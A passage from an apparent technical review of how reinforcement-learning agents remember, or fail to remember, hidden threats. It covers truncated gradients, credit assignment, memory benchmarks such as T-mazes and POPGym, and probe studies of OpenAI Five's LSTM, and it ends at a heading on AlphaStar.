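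∂h_t/∂θ ≈ Σ_(k=t−T to t) (∂h_t/∂h_k) · (∂h_k/∂θ)

The sum omits every step before t − T. The forward calculation doesn't change, so the recurrent state can still carry old information into the window. But errors inside the window can't train the network to store an observation from before it. With T = 100, the training signal from a loss to enemy aircraft reaches back about 13 seconds of play, so it doesn't reach the sighting four minutes earlier. Some agents train with much shorter windows, such as the 16 steps used for OpenAI Five, a program that plays the game Dota 2.

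The extreme case is streaming reinforcement learning, where the window shrinks to one step and an agent learns from each observation as it arrives, storing no past data. Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, tested such agents on a memory task with delays of 2 to 128 steps. They used a network of recurrent trace units, whose simple structure lets the computer keep an exact running record of how each weight has influenced the state. Agents trained with this record maintained their performance, but performance collapsed when the same kind of network used one-step truncated gradients. Since only the training method differed, truncation caused the failure.

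Truncation also makes it harder for a network to learn what to ignore. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) describes a task in which observations more than ten steps old don't affect the reward. Derivatives of the networks' reward predictions showed that the predictions still depended on much older observations. This happened even without truncation, so truncation was not the only cause. But a truncated gradient doesn't reach those observations, so it can't directly correct their influence.

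### How memory can outlast the window

Despite truncation, some agents remember much further back than their training window. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents received their own position and heading but could not see. They learned from segments of 256 steps and succeeded in 95% of trials in unfamiliar houses.

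Wijmans and colleagues measured how much history the agents used by rebuilding the recurrent state from only the last k observations. With k = 1, success was almost zero. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000, roughly four times the length of a training segment. Restarting an LSTM in the middle of a trial could itself impair its performance, which would exaggerate the value of old observations. But agents trained to use 256 steps also did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

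Value estimates can help memory outlast the training window. Many agents learn a function V(h) that predicts future reward from the recurrent state h. At the end of a window, V(h) stands in for the rewards that come later. Suppose the network has learned that a state containing a record of the enemy building often precedes a loss. If a window ends before the attack, V(h) at the end of that window will be lower after a sighting. To predict this lower value from earlier in the window, the network has to record the building. This learning can then spread to earlier windows, one at a time.

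This only works if some trace of the building has survived to the edge, since V(h) cannot depend on a fact that is missing from h. An informed critic, a value network that is given hidden facts during training, avoids this problem. Discounting also limits the process, because agents usually multiply a reward n steps ahead by γ^n, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a loss four minutes away counts for about 0.000000014 of its full size.

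*General Value Function Networks* (2018) provides evidence that learning to make predictions can replace passing gradients back through many time steps. Each part of the network's state learns to predict a future quantity, using later predictions as targets. These networks were less sensitive to gradient truncation than ordinary recurrent networks, and in many cases needed gradients from only one step.

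A recurrent state can also preserve information without being trained to. Eberhard and colleagues' memory traces decay at a fixed rate, so the agent only has to learn how to read them. Wang and colleagues' GRU with random recurrent weights matched a trained one because its state already retained the cue.

Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, measured how useful memory is if no gradient passes back through it. They trained a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, to follow a path without observing its velocity, which the policy had to infer from earlier positions. Without any memory, the policy's final tracking error was 107% higher than the full policy's. With memory, but with the gradients through the stored content cut, the error was only 34% higher. The policy had learned to use stored information even though it was never trained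 on how storing that information affected later errors. These policies were Transformers, which look back at stored steps directly, and each flight lasted only 32 steps.

Finally, a network can reuse what it learns from short delays, because it applies the same weights at every step. If it learns to hold a cue for ten steps, the same gates may hold it for longer. Bengio and colleagues found that starting with short sequences quickly brought the weights into the right region on two of their problems. Training this way helps only if short versions of the problem exist, and it may not produce a slow enough decay. A forget gate of 0.99 loses almost all of a signal over five minutes, but it preserves 90% over ten steps, so training on a ten-step task does little to raise it.

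### Memory and credit assignment

A player has to remember what a scout saw and also learn that sending the scout was worthwhile. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate length for each of these demands. A policy's memory length is often hard to calculate, so the paper proves that the memory length of the best policies cannot exceed how far back the expected reward or the next observation depends on history, whichever is longer.

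For credit assignment, let G_n(a) be the expected total reward over the next n steps if the agent takes action a now and then follows its policy. The credit assignment length is the smallest n for which a best action a* satisfies

G_n(a*) > G_n(a) for every action a that is not among the best

Credit assignment length measures how long the agent must wait before a good choice pays off more than a bad one. For a task, it is the longest such wait that an optimal policy encounters. This definition covers only actions. Vanishing gradients make it hard to learn which observation to store, but that problem falls under memory here.

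Ni and colleagues estimated these lengths for tasks that last T steps:

| Task | Memory length | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | T | 1 |
| Umbrella Length | 1 | T |
| Active T-maze | T | T |

In the passive T-maze described earlier, the agent sees the cue at the start. It loses a little reward whenever it falls behind, so it gets immediate feedback that walking forward is right. In Umbrella Length, the agent decides at the start whether to take an umbrella, but the choice affects its reward only at the end. The relevant facts remain visible throughout, so the agent doesn't need memory. In the active T-maze, the cue is one step behind the starting point. The agent has to step away from the goal to see it, and this detour brings no reward until the end.

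Ni and colleagues found that Transformers succeeded in the passive T-maze at memory lengths of up to 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. An agent that walks straight ahead and guesses scores 0.5. The failing LSTMs scored less than that, so forgetting the cue does not fully explain their failure.

In the active T-maze, both LSTMs and Transformers failed at a length of 250. The passive version had shown that Transformers could remember for that long, and judging by their scores, they reached the junction in the active version too. Ni and colleagues concluded that credit assignment was the bottleneck. Transformers did better than LSTMs at lengths of about 100, and extra layers helped up to that length. But four layers did no better than two, and neither solved the longer mazes.

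Later results show that 250 steps is not a fixed limit. *MATE* (2026) tested a network whose memory is a running sum of learned codes, one for each step of experience. This network did well in both mazes at every length tested. In the active maze, an LSTM matched it up to a length of 400 and declined at 600. A GPT-2 Transformer was perfect in the passive maze but scored lower in the active one, which still fits the distinction between memory and credit assignment. But the LSTM's success at 400 suggests that its failure at 250 in 2023 was due to the training setup as well as the type of network.

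Li and colleagues separated two similar learning signals in one task. One trained the policy to summarize its observations for storage. The other passed back through the simulated physics to the earlier actions that led to those observations. When they weakened the gradient between successive physical states by 20% per step, cutting the second signal no longer increased the error, but cutting the first still did. This pattern held in 14 of 16 new training runs. It did not hold for a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, where the first signal could replace the second even without the weakening.

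### When remembering earns nothing

Even with a perfect gradient, an agent learns to remember only if remembering improves its reward. When Li and colleagues let the quadrotor observe its exact velocity, removing its memory did not increase the error, and cutting the gradients through memory changed the error by no more than 0.3%. The current observation already contained what the policy needed, so training did not favor a better memory. If that observation later became unavailable, the agent might have no substitute for it.

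An agent can also earn most of its reward without remembering. In Passive Visual Match, another task that Ni and colleagues tested, the agent sees a color, collects apples for a while, and then earns a bonus for choosing the door of the same color. A longer apple phase adds apples, so the bonus becomes a smaller share of the total reward. In long versions, Transformer agents collected many more apples than LSTM agents, but both chose the right door only about a third of the time, close to the rate for guessing. Total reward alone would not have shown this failure. The smaller incentive may not fully explain it, because the delay also grew.

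Sometimes a network learns to leave information out of its memory. Wijmans and colleagues found that their blind agents' memories preserved the useful route to the goal but lost detours. When they gave one agent's final memory to a second agent, it took shortcuts past the first agent's detours. Leaving out detours is efficient for navigation, but a network can leave out a rare threat in the same way.

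Suppose a hidden threat appears in 2% of training games, and in a tenth of those the agent forgets it and the opponent takes advantage, turning a win into a loss. Remembering the threat then raises the win rate by only 0.2 percentage points. With win rates near 50%, someone comparing two versions of the agent would need about a million games with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Training can use more detailed signals than wins and losses, but this small benefit still has to be distinguished from larger ones.

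*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit of memory as the ratio of what a player earns with perfect recall to what the player earns without it. In one example, the best strategy earns 2/3 without perfect recall and 3/2 with it, a ratio of 2.25. Complete information would raise the earnings to 2, but the ratio excludes this gain because it comes from facts the player never observed.

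Recall can even do harm when other players are involved. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that can steal a customer's money after a free trial. If the bot cannot remember whether the trial is over, it has a reason to behave honestly, because stealing too early would expose it. The customer can then trust it, and both profit. A bot with perfect recall would wait for the trial to end and steal the money. The customer expects this and refuses to deal with it, so both end up worse off.

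The value of recall therefore depends on how the other players behave. If the training opponents never exploit a forgotten building, the ratio for remembering it is 1, and training does not reinforce the memory. A new opponent that attacks from that building can make the same memory decisive, but an agent with fixed weights cannot learn this during the game.

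## What do controlled tests show about where memory fails?

When an agent loses its base to a threat it saw earlier, it may have failed at any of several stages, and researchers can rarely tell which from a full game. They therefore also test memory in small artificial tasks, where they control what the agent sees, when it sees it, and when it needs the information.

### The T-maze

The T-maze described earlier reduces a distant threat to one bit. The agent sees a cue for left or right, walks down a corridor of L squares where nothing repeats the cue, and at the junction has to turn the way the cue indicated.

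The agent always sees the cue, so it cannot fail because it missed it. It has only two possible answers, so it is unlikely to remember the cue and still respond badly. If the agent fails even in a corridor of one or two squares, it probably has not learned to store the cue or to act on it. If it succeeds in short corridors but fails in long ones, its memory of the cue probably faded or later observations overwrote it.

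An agent without memory turns the right way half the time, so scores need some conversion. Suppose an agent still has the cue in a fraction p of trials and guesses in the others. Its success rate s is then

s = p + (1 − p)/2, which gives p = 2s − 1

A score of 75% therefore means that the agent kept the cue in only half of the trials.

Some T-mazes test credit assignment as well as memory. Ni and colleagues estimated that the credit assignment length is as long as the memory length in Bakker's 2001 T-maze and the later one by Lambrechts and colleagues. An agent can fail such a maze because it never learned that walking to the junction leads to a reward, a problem the passive T-maze avoids.

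### How far back a test reaches

To describe what a test requires, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, define the correlation horizon, the delay between an event and the decision that depends on it. If the event begins at step t_e and lasts for Δt further steps, and the decision comes at step t_r, the horizon is

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

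In the T-maze, the cue appears only at step 0, so Δt is 0. The agent turns at step L, so the horizon is L + 1. For the enemy building in the StarCraft example, the horizon is about 650 steps.

Cherepanov and colleagues judge whether a task tests long memory by comparing the horizon ξ with the agent's context length K, the number of recent steps the agent takes in at once. For a Transformer, K is the size of its window. Even a long horizon does not test long memory if ξ is no larger than K, because the cue is still in the input when the agent decides and the agent does not have to remember it. A task tests whether an agent can use information from outside its window only if every horizon in the task is longer than K.

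One experiment compared Transformer agents with context windows of 22 and 14 steps on MiniGrid-Memory, in which an agent sees an object at the start and has to pick the matching one at the end of a corridor. When the corridor length varied, so that the horizon ranged from 7 to 22 steps, both agents had high success rates. When the horizon was fixed at 22 steps, the agent with the 14-step window failed. It had passed the mixed test without any memory beyond its window because many of the episodes were short enough to fit inside. If all 16 horizons from 7 to 22 were equally common, an agent with that window could solve the eight that fit, guess on the rest, and still score 75%.

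Many published tasks mix short and long horizons in this way. Cherepanov and colleagues give these estimates:

| Task | What the agent has to recall | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | A direction | L + 1 | L + 1 |
| RepeatPrevious (easy) | A value shown a few steps earlier | 5 | 5 |
| Autoencode (easy) | A shuffled deck of cards | 2 | 104 |
| ViZDoom-Two-Colors | A color seen earlier | 2 | 2,055 |
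| Memory Maze (15 × 15) | Places in a maze | 45 | 4,000 |

The longest horizons in the last two tasks exceed the 650 steps of the StarCraft example. But an agent with a 100-step window could earn part of the reward in either task, so a good average score would not show that an agent could remember the building.

Cherepanov and colleagues also trained an LSTM and a Decision Transformer to imitate recorded T-maze runs, then tested them in corridors of other lengths. A Decision Transformer predicts the next action from a window of past steps and a target total reward. It solved corridors up to the length it had trained on and failed in longer ones, while the LSTM often solved corridors much longer than those it had trained on. But when the training corridors were long, the Decision Transformer did better. At a training length of 300, it succeeded every time and the LSTM succeeded 87% of the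 time, which corresponds to keeping the cue in 74% of trials and choosing a turn at random in the rest. At 600 and 900, the LSTM's success rate fell sharply, and the Decision Transformer still did well.

These agents failed for different reasons. The Decision Transformer had no access to anything outside its window. The LSTM had no fixed cutoff, but it was hard to train over long delays, which Cherepanov and colleagues attribute to vanishing gradients. A test that trains and evaluates agents on the same corridor length would reveal only the LSTM's training problem.

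Cherepanov and colleagues call memory long-term when ξ is greater than K, and they set K to 1 for a recurrent network because it takes in one step at a time. An LSTM that recalls a cue from two steps ago therefore has "long-term memory", while a Transformer that recalls one from 900 steps ago inside its window has only "short-term memory". These labels describe how an agent retrieves past information, but an agent can respond to a threat only if it can still use the sighting after the required number of steps, by either route. They also treat memory and credit assignment as one ability, so a failure at a long horizon can come from either.

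### POPGym

In *POPGym*, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) assembled 15 partially observable tasks, each with at least three levels of difficulty, and 13 ways of giving an agent memory or withholding it. Most tests of memory at the time involved finding a way through a maze or building, which is a narrow skill and can require surprisingly little memory. An agent can explore all of a maze without loops by following the wall. If the maze has loops and the agent gets stuck circling one, a little randomness in its actions can free it. Morad and colleagues confirmed that agents without memory could compete with agents that had it in some navigation tasks.

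Their collection therefore includes tasks that test memory in other ways. In Count Recall, the agent keeps running counts of the values it has seen. In Concentration, it turns over pairs of cards and has to remember where each one is. Minesweeper comes closest to tracking a threat. The agent chooses squares on a grid, and each observation gives only the latest square and the number of mines next to it. The mines are hidden and choosing one ends the game, so the agent has to infer where they are by combining clues from different turns.

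The 13 models included two controls. One received only the current observation, and the other also received the current time step, because an agent with a clock can follow a schedule that looks like memory. The remaining models ranged from the plain recurrent networks of 1990 to networks based on attention, the mechanism that Transformers use to look back at stored steps. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) reports that the best performer was the GRU, a simple gated network, trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. As of 2023, newer designs had not outperformed it on these small tasks, many of which a network could learn on a home computer within two hours, but the result is too old to rank the networks available now.

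Even a well-designed memory task can have a shortcut that requires little memory. In POPGym's Repeat First, the agent sees one of four values, marked as the one to remember, then a stream of random values, and earns reward at each step for naming the first. The task runs to 831 steps, but Ni and colleagues list the memory length of the best policy as 2. Morad and colleagues count the previous action as part of the observation, so an agent that answered correctly one step ago can see that answer and repeat it.

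### The same game with and without hidden information

An agent can score low in a partially observable game because it forgot, or because it plays badly even when it can see everything. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built tasks that separate these explanations. (This is not the GRU study by Wang, He and Jin.) POPGym Arcade contains ten small video games, each with a fully visible and a partially visible version. Each version comes in three difficulties and two screen sizes, for a total of 120 environments. Both versions of a game have the same rules, screen format and five possible actions, and differ only in what the agent can see. In the partially visible version of Breakout, for example, the ball disappears.

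Let J be the average total reward. For an agent with memory, Wang and colleagues compute

observability gap = J(memory, full view) − J(memory, partial view)

memory bias = J(memory, full view) − J(no memory, full view)

The observability gap is the reward the agent loses when it has to reconstruct hidden information. The memory bias is the effect of adding a memory where none is needed. This effect may be negative because the larger network is harder to train, or positive because the extra parameters help in some other way.

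Results for the easy version of Battleship, in which the agent searches a grid for hidden ships, show why both numbers matter. The LRU in this table is a linear recurrence, and the MinGRU is a simplified GRU that trains faster. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Agent | Full view | Partial view | Observability gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | none |
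| LRU | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| MinGRU | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Transformer | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.50 |

The Transformer scored only 0.20 even with the full view, when it had nothing to remember, so its main problem was learning to play. Its partial-view score was the lowest, below even that of the agent with no memory, but this doesn't show that it had the worst memory. The LRU scored almost as well with the partial view as with the full view, so it remembered its earlier shots well enough for this game.

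The same LRU did much worse in Navigator, a game that requires an internal map. Even at the easy level, its score fell from 0.91 with the full view to 0.44 with the partial view. A network can therefore remember one kind of fact well and another poorly. Wang and colleagues also varied memory size in Battleship and Minesweeper. Larger memories tended to narrow the observability gap but worsen the memory bias, so the extra capacity helped agents reconstruct what was hidden but made them harder to train.

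The observability gap can reflect problems other than forgetting. On the hard level of Battleship, the LRU scored higher with the partial view (0.60) than with the full view (0.47), although the full view contains everything the agent needs, so training must have worked less well on the fully visible version. Where the gap is large, the agent may have failed to write the information to memory, keep it there, or use it.

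### Which past observations affect a decision

To see what agents take from their past, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each old observation influences the agent's present estimates of value. The agent assigns a value Q to each possible action, its estimate of the reward that will follow. A small change in the screen at step t, carried forward through the memory, changes the values at the final step n. The gradient measures how sensitive Q is to that change. Adding up the sensitivities for all pixels and actions gives a total g_t for each past step. The share of step t is

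δ_t = g_t / (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_n)

These shares add up to 1. Wang and colleagues rescale every game to the same length, average the shares over many games, and call the result the recall density.

In the fully visible games, the current screen contains everything that matters for the decision, so an ideal agent would give older screens no weight, and all of the recall density would fall at the end of the game. Wang and colleagues divided games into thirds and found density in all three for every task and every type of memory they tested. They call this value smearing, meaning that the agent's value estimates depend on parts of the past that have no bearing on the outcome.

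The smearing is unlikely to come from one particular learning algorithm. It persisted with a discount factor of 0, when the network had to predict only the immediate reward. It also appeared with PPO, where old screens influenced the choice of action, and in three games with DQN, which learns from a store of past experience. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* had found a similar dependence on irrelevant observations in a single task, and the newer results extend that finding to ten games.

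Recall density relies on gradients, so it can miss a fact that a network stores by latching onto a stable value, even if the decision depends on that fact completely. A low share for the moment of a sighting therefore does not prove that the agent forgot the threat. The shares are also relative, so when total sensitivity is very small, even a large share may not change any action.

### When an old observation corrupts later decisions

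Relying on irrelevant screens does little harm as long as those screens resemble the ones in training. To test what happens when a screen looks different, Wang and colleagues recorded a trained agent's run in CartPole, a simple task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They added random noise to a single screen, fed the sequence through the network again, and compared its outputs with the originals. Every later screen was unchanged, so only the network's memory could carry the effect of the noise forward.

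With an LRU, one corrupted screen still changed the agent's preferred action in some cases 50 and 100 steps later, even though the current screen was normal and fully informative. Wang and colleagues call this recurrent state contamination. In further tests, they observed it with a GRU and with a linear Transformer, which also compresses the past into a fixed-size state.

Contamination is a memory failure that the enemy-building example leaves out. The network retains information it should have discarded, and this distorts its response to the present. In a strategy game, an unusual opening by the opponent could in principle act like the noisy screen and affect decisions long after it stopped mattering. The experiment does not establish how often that would happen, because CartPole is an easy task, the noise did not resemble anything in the game, and the recorded sequence gave the agent no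 chance to act on its changed preferences and correct the result.

### Replacing an outdated fact

A standard T-maze rewards an agent for never changing its memory, but an agent that tracks moving enemies must update its memory with each new sighting. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests of this ability. In these tests, each new fact makes an old one wrong, whereas the endless tasks in other suites, such as Memory Gym, keep adding to the list of things to remember.

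The Endless T-Maze is a chain of T-mazes. A new cue appears at the start of each corridor and replaces the previous one. The agent gains 1 point for a correct turn, loses 1 for a wrong turn, and loses 0.01 if it does anything but walk forward on the way to the junction. All corridors have the same length in the fixed version, while the random version varies each corridor's length up to a maximum so that the agent can't rely on a constant delay.

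The study compared five agents:

- an LSTM
- GTrXL, a Transformer with added gates that also stores results from earlier segments of the game
- Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM), which records the past as a set of traces that fade at different exponential rates
- Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM), which stores the past in a matrix and learns which entries to strengthen or weaken
- a network without memory

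The table gives the percentage of trials that each agent completed with corridors up to ten squares long. The last column gives the completion rate for guessing at every junction.

| Version | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed | 3 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 16 | 12.5 |
| Fixed | 5 | 69 | 100 | 52 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
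| Fixed | 10 | 83 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Random | 1 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 57 | 24 | 50 |
| Random | 3 | 98 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Random | 5 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Random | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agents differ most clearly in the random version. FFM was perfect with one corridor of random length, so it could hold a cue, but it never completed the maze with three corridors. The LSTM succeeded in at least 98% of trials however many corridors there were. With a maximum length of five squares, the LSTM was perfect in every condition, while FFM fell from 92% with one random corridor to 43% with three and 3% with five.

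A likely reason is that in the fixed version the relevant cue is always the same number of steps old when the agent reaches the junction. An agent can learn to read whatever arrived ten steps ago and let the rest fade on a fixed schedule. With random lengths, the number of steps between the previous cue and the current one varies, so the agent has to clear its memory when a new cue arrives. An LSTM can do this by closing its forget gate, but the traces in FFM fade at the same rates whatever the agent sees.

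The GTrXL results are weaker evidence about rewriting, because it scored close to chance even with a single corridor, where it had nothing to rewrite. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that it trains unstably when rewards are rare. Ni and colleagues trained Transformers that could hold a cue for 1,500 steps, so Transformers as a class can pass the single-corridor test. GTrXL also completed 61% of trials with ten fixed corridors of five squares but only 4% with five such corridors, a difference that remains unexplained.

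Some of the averages are uncertain. The paper reports spread as the standard error over ten training runs, which cannot exceed 0.17 for scores between 0 and 1, yet it lists 0.31 for the LSTM's 69%. Either the study used fewer runs in some conditions or the figure measures something else. In both cases the runs differed widely, so the LSTM's dip in the fixed version may come from a few runs that failed to learn. The differences in the random version are much too large for this to matter.

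Shchendrigin and colleagues compared the LSTM with a GRU and with a plain recurrent network that has no gates to find out why the LSTM succeeded. The plain network succeeded in only a few conditions. The GRU still worked when the number of corridors changed after training, and to a limited extent when the length changed. The LSTM performed best on new lengths. The researchers conclude that gates matter for rewriting and propose that a learned forget gate is the key part. Their comparison is better evidence that gates matter than that the forget gate is key, because a GRU also has a learned gate that replaces old content and the networks differ in other ways too. Removing only the forget gate from an LSTM would test its role more directly.

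The LSTM succeeded in the Endless T-Maze, where every new cue replaces the old one. In the matching task used by Pöppel and colleagues, the network must also determine whether a new item is a better match than the stored one, and LSTMs had trouble replacing the stored value when it was. The results may differ because LSTMs are good at simple replacement but poor at conditional replacement.

### Tracking threats that move

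An agent can err by forgetting a threat or by acting on its old position. Suppose one scout sees the enemy army north of the base, and a later scout sees it to the east. An agent that has lost both sightings has no reason to defend either side, while one that failed to replace the first with the second sends its troops north and leaves the east open.

If each cue in the Endless T-Maze is equally likely to be left or right, an agent that guesses and an agent that still follows the previous cue are both right half the time, so their success rates can't distinguish them. But the second agent's wrong turns always match the previous cue, while the guesser's match it only about half the time. Comparing an agent's errors with the previous cue would therefore show whether it needs a memory that lasts longer or one that changes more readily.

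Real threats also come in groups, and a new sighting usually updates only one of them. The other test by Shchendrigin and colleagues, Color-Cubes, has this structure. Three cubes of different colors lie on a 5-by-5 grid, and the agent has to reach three targets in turn, each specified by color. It sees the cubes' colors at the start and then has to remember which is which. While it walks, cubes other than the target may jump to new squares. The target color changes after each success, so a cube that didn't matter before may become the target.

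In the medium version, the agent sees the colors and positions again after a jump. In the extreme version, it sees only the positions and has to work out which cube moved. A StarCraft player faces a similar problem when an unidentified group of units appears on the map. If the player knows where two of three enemy groups are, the unidentified group must be the third, and its old position is now empty.

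All five agents failed every trial of the medium and extreme versions. In a trivial version with one cube and one target, FFM, SHM and GTrXL always succeeded and the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time. So the LSTM's advantage in the Endless T-Maze did not carry over to a different kind of task, even one without rewriting.

Because every agent failed, the result is hard to interpret. The agents may have been unable to update one record while keeping the others, or they may have been unable to learn the task for reasons unrelated to memory, such as the rarity of completing all three searches. A fully observable version of the task, like those in POPGym Arcade, would help distinguish these explanations. If the same agents succeeded when they could always see the colors, memory would be the likely cause of the original failure. If they still failed, the original test would not be evidence about their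 ability to rewrite memory.

### From small tasks to large game agents

The Endless T-Maze requires an agent to remember one bit at a time, for at most 11 steps. Agents such as AlphaStar had far larger networks and trained on far more experience, so a small agent's failure is weak evidence that a large one would fail. Even among small agents, memory limits vary with the training setup, as the differing T-maze results for LSTMs show.

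An agent that succeeds in a small task may still fail to remember what matters in a strategy game. A T-maze clearly marks the one fact that matters, and an agent that forgets it loses reward in half of the trials. In a strategy game, forgetting a particular building may rarely lose the agent the game, so an agent could remember the cue perfectly in the maze and still never learn to store the building in memory. These tests mainly measure how well agents keep, replace and use information, and provide much less evidence about how agents choose what to store.

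An agent can also make up for a poor memory in a full game. If it has forgotten the building, it may still see the first aircraft early enough to respond, or it may build anti-aircraft defenses in every game as a precaution. Small tasks usually remove these alternatives so that the agent can succeed only by remembering. But a game can also be harder than a small task, because a human opponent may deliberately hide an army where the agent last saw nothing, whereas the cubes in Color-Cubes jump at random.

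The methods used in controlled tests apply to complex games better than the scores do. Researchers could make a fully visible version of StarCraft by removing the fog, although they would have to train a second agent. They could add an unfamiliar event to a recorded game and measure how long it affects the agent's choices. They can also examine the recurrent state of an existing agent, as OpenAI's researchers did with probes trained on OpenAI Five.

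## Did the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents lose track of earlier threats?

In 2018 and 2019, two recurrent agents beat professional players at long games with hidden information: OpenAI Five at Dota 2 and AlphaStar at StarCraft II. Both are dated as measures of what game-playing agents can do, but they are relevant here because each relied on an LSTM for thousands of steps against opponents who could hide from it.

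There is no direct evidence on whether either agent forgot earlier threats. The main papers on the two agents report no test of whether the LSTM kept a record of an enemy that had gone out of sight. The indirect evidence consists of probes that looked for plans, one famous defeat, the impressions of players and spectators, and later comparisons of agents with and without memory.

### What OpenAI Five had to remember

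In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team sees only the area near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that chose an action 7.5 times a second, so a 45-minute game took about 20,000 steps. A single-layer LSTM with 4,096 units contained 84% of the network's 159 million parameters. Five copies of the network each controlled one hero, with the same weights but separate recurrent states.

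Training passed error signals back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. A full game contains about 1,250 such windows, and the recurrent state carried information from one to the next.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game. These results don't show whether it often forgot important threats, because it could have won as often if few opponents knew how to exploit its lapses.

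The LSTM also did not have to remember where enemy heroes were last seen, because its input supplied those positions at every step. Most units disappeared from the input when the fog hid them, but for a hidden enemy hero, the input repeated the last observation from when the hero was visible. It also showed whether the hero was currently in sight and how long ago the team had last seen it. This resembles the simple rule that Synnaeve and colleagues tested in StarCraft, which keeps every enemy unit at its last known position.

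OpenAI's engineers put other records directly into the agent's input. Roshan, a powerful monster that either team can kill for valuable items, returns after an uncertain delay. The input gave the shortest and longest time until its return and showed whether it was definitely alive or definitely dead, in effect a small hand-coded belief state. The input also included each visible unit's health over the last 16 steps. The engineers kept improving these aids during training, and the project's list of major changes includes a better observation of "stale" enemy heroes in November 2018, five months into the run.

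This left the LSTM to remember hidden units other than heroes, the route a hero had taken before vanishing, and any information it had gathered about the opponents' habits. It also had to help infer where a hidden hero might have gone since the last sighting. A mistake in that inference would not count as forgetting, because the last sighting was still in the agent's observations.

Berner and colleagues do not report a version without the LSTM or without the last-seen entries, so their results don't show how much either contributed. They doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units in August 2018, but did so partway through a long run in which many other things changed. They acknowledge that they made many choices, including some major ones, without full comparisons.

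OpenAI repeated the training once, in 2019, when it trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. After two months and about a fifth of the original compute, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The training method therefore succeeded a second time, but Rerun had the same LSTM size and 16-step window, so the result doesn't show how a different memory would have affected play.

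### Plans in OpenAI Five's recurrent state

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained probes to predict future events from the LSTM's state. The events included the hero's team destroying an enemy tower, the enemy destroying one of the team's own buildings, and the hero reaching a certain place on the map. Each probe was a small neural network, and its target at step t was

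y_t = max(γ · y_(t+1), x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The target is close to 1 just before the event, 0.78 when the event is 30 seconds away, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. If the event never happens, the target stays near 0.

The training data came in 34-second slices, and many events happened after a slice ended. In those cases, the probe's own prediction at the end of the slice replaced the unseen outcome as the training target. Value functions learn about distant rewards in the same way.

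Raiman and colleagues used 4,000 games to choose the cutoff above which a probe's output counted as a prediction that an event would happen. They then tested the probes on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself and recorded how early each correct prediction appeared. They concluded that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The probes could predict events further ahead with later versions of the agent than with the first ones.

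The training window was 2.1 seconds long, so 30 seconds is about 14 times its length and 90 seconds is about 42 times. The agent's plans could therefore extend beyond the window used to train it. According to Berner and colleagues, most of the probes passed no gradient back to the LSTM, so the information they found was already in the LSTM's state.

But an agent can follow a plan for a minute without the network storing it that long. Suppose five healthy heroes are walking toward a weak tower. The current observation contains enough information to plan an attack, and so will the next one. Because the LSTM's state also reflects its latest input, a probe could find the plan there even if the network recomputed it at every step. A second probe given only the current observation would help distinguish a stored plan from a recomputed one. If it predicted the attack equally well, the first probe's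 success would not be evidence of memory. Raiman and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The examples from OpenAI Five's match against OG don't settle whether the network stored plans. In the second game, the probes predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. OpenAI Five approached that tower 27 seconds later, and by then the probes also predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero arrived to defend the second tower, and that prediction disappeared. The network may have stored a plan and then dropped it, or it may have had no stored plan and only reacted to the hero's arrival.

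The predictions most relevant to distant threats are those about the enemy destroying the team's own buildings. These kept improving through version 56,000, the last one tested, while predictions of the team's own attacks stopped improving around version 10,000. But accurate predictions do not prove that the LSTM remembered hidden attackers, because its input continued to include where the team had last seen each enemy hero.

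A test of memory would have to probe for past observations. Researchers could collect moments when a group of minor enemy units walked into the fog and measure how long a probe could recover the group's size and direction. Such units vanish from the input when they are hidden, so if a probe could still recover this information a minute later, that would be strong evidence that the LSTM had kept it, provided that it could not be inferred from anything still visible.

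### What AlphaStar had to remember

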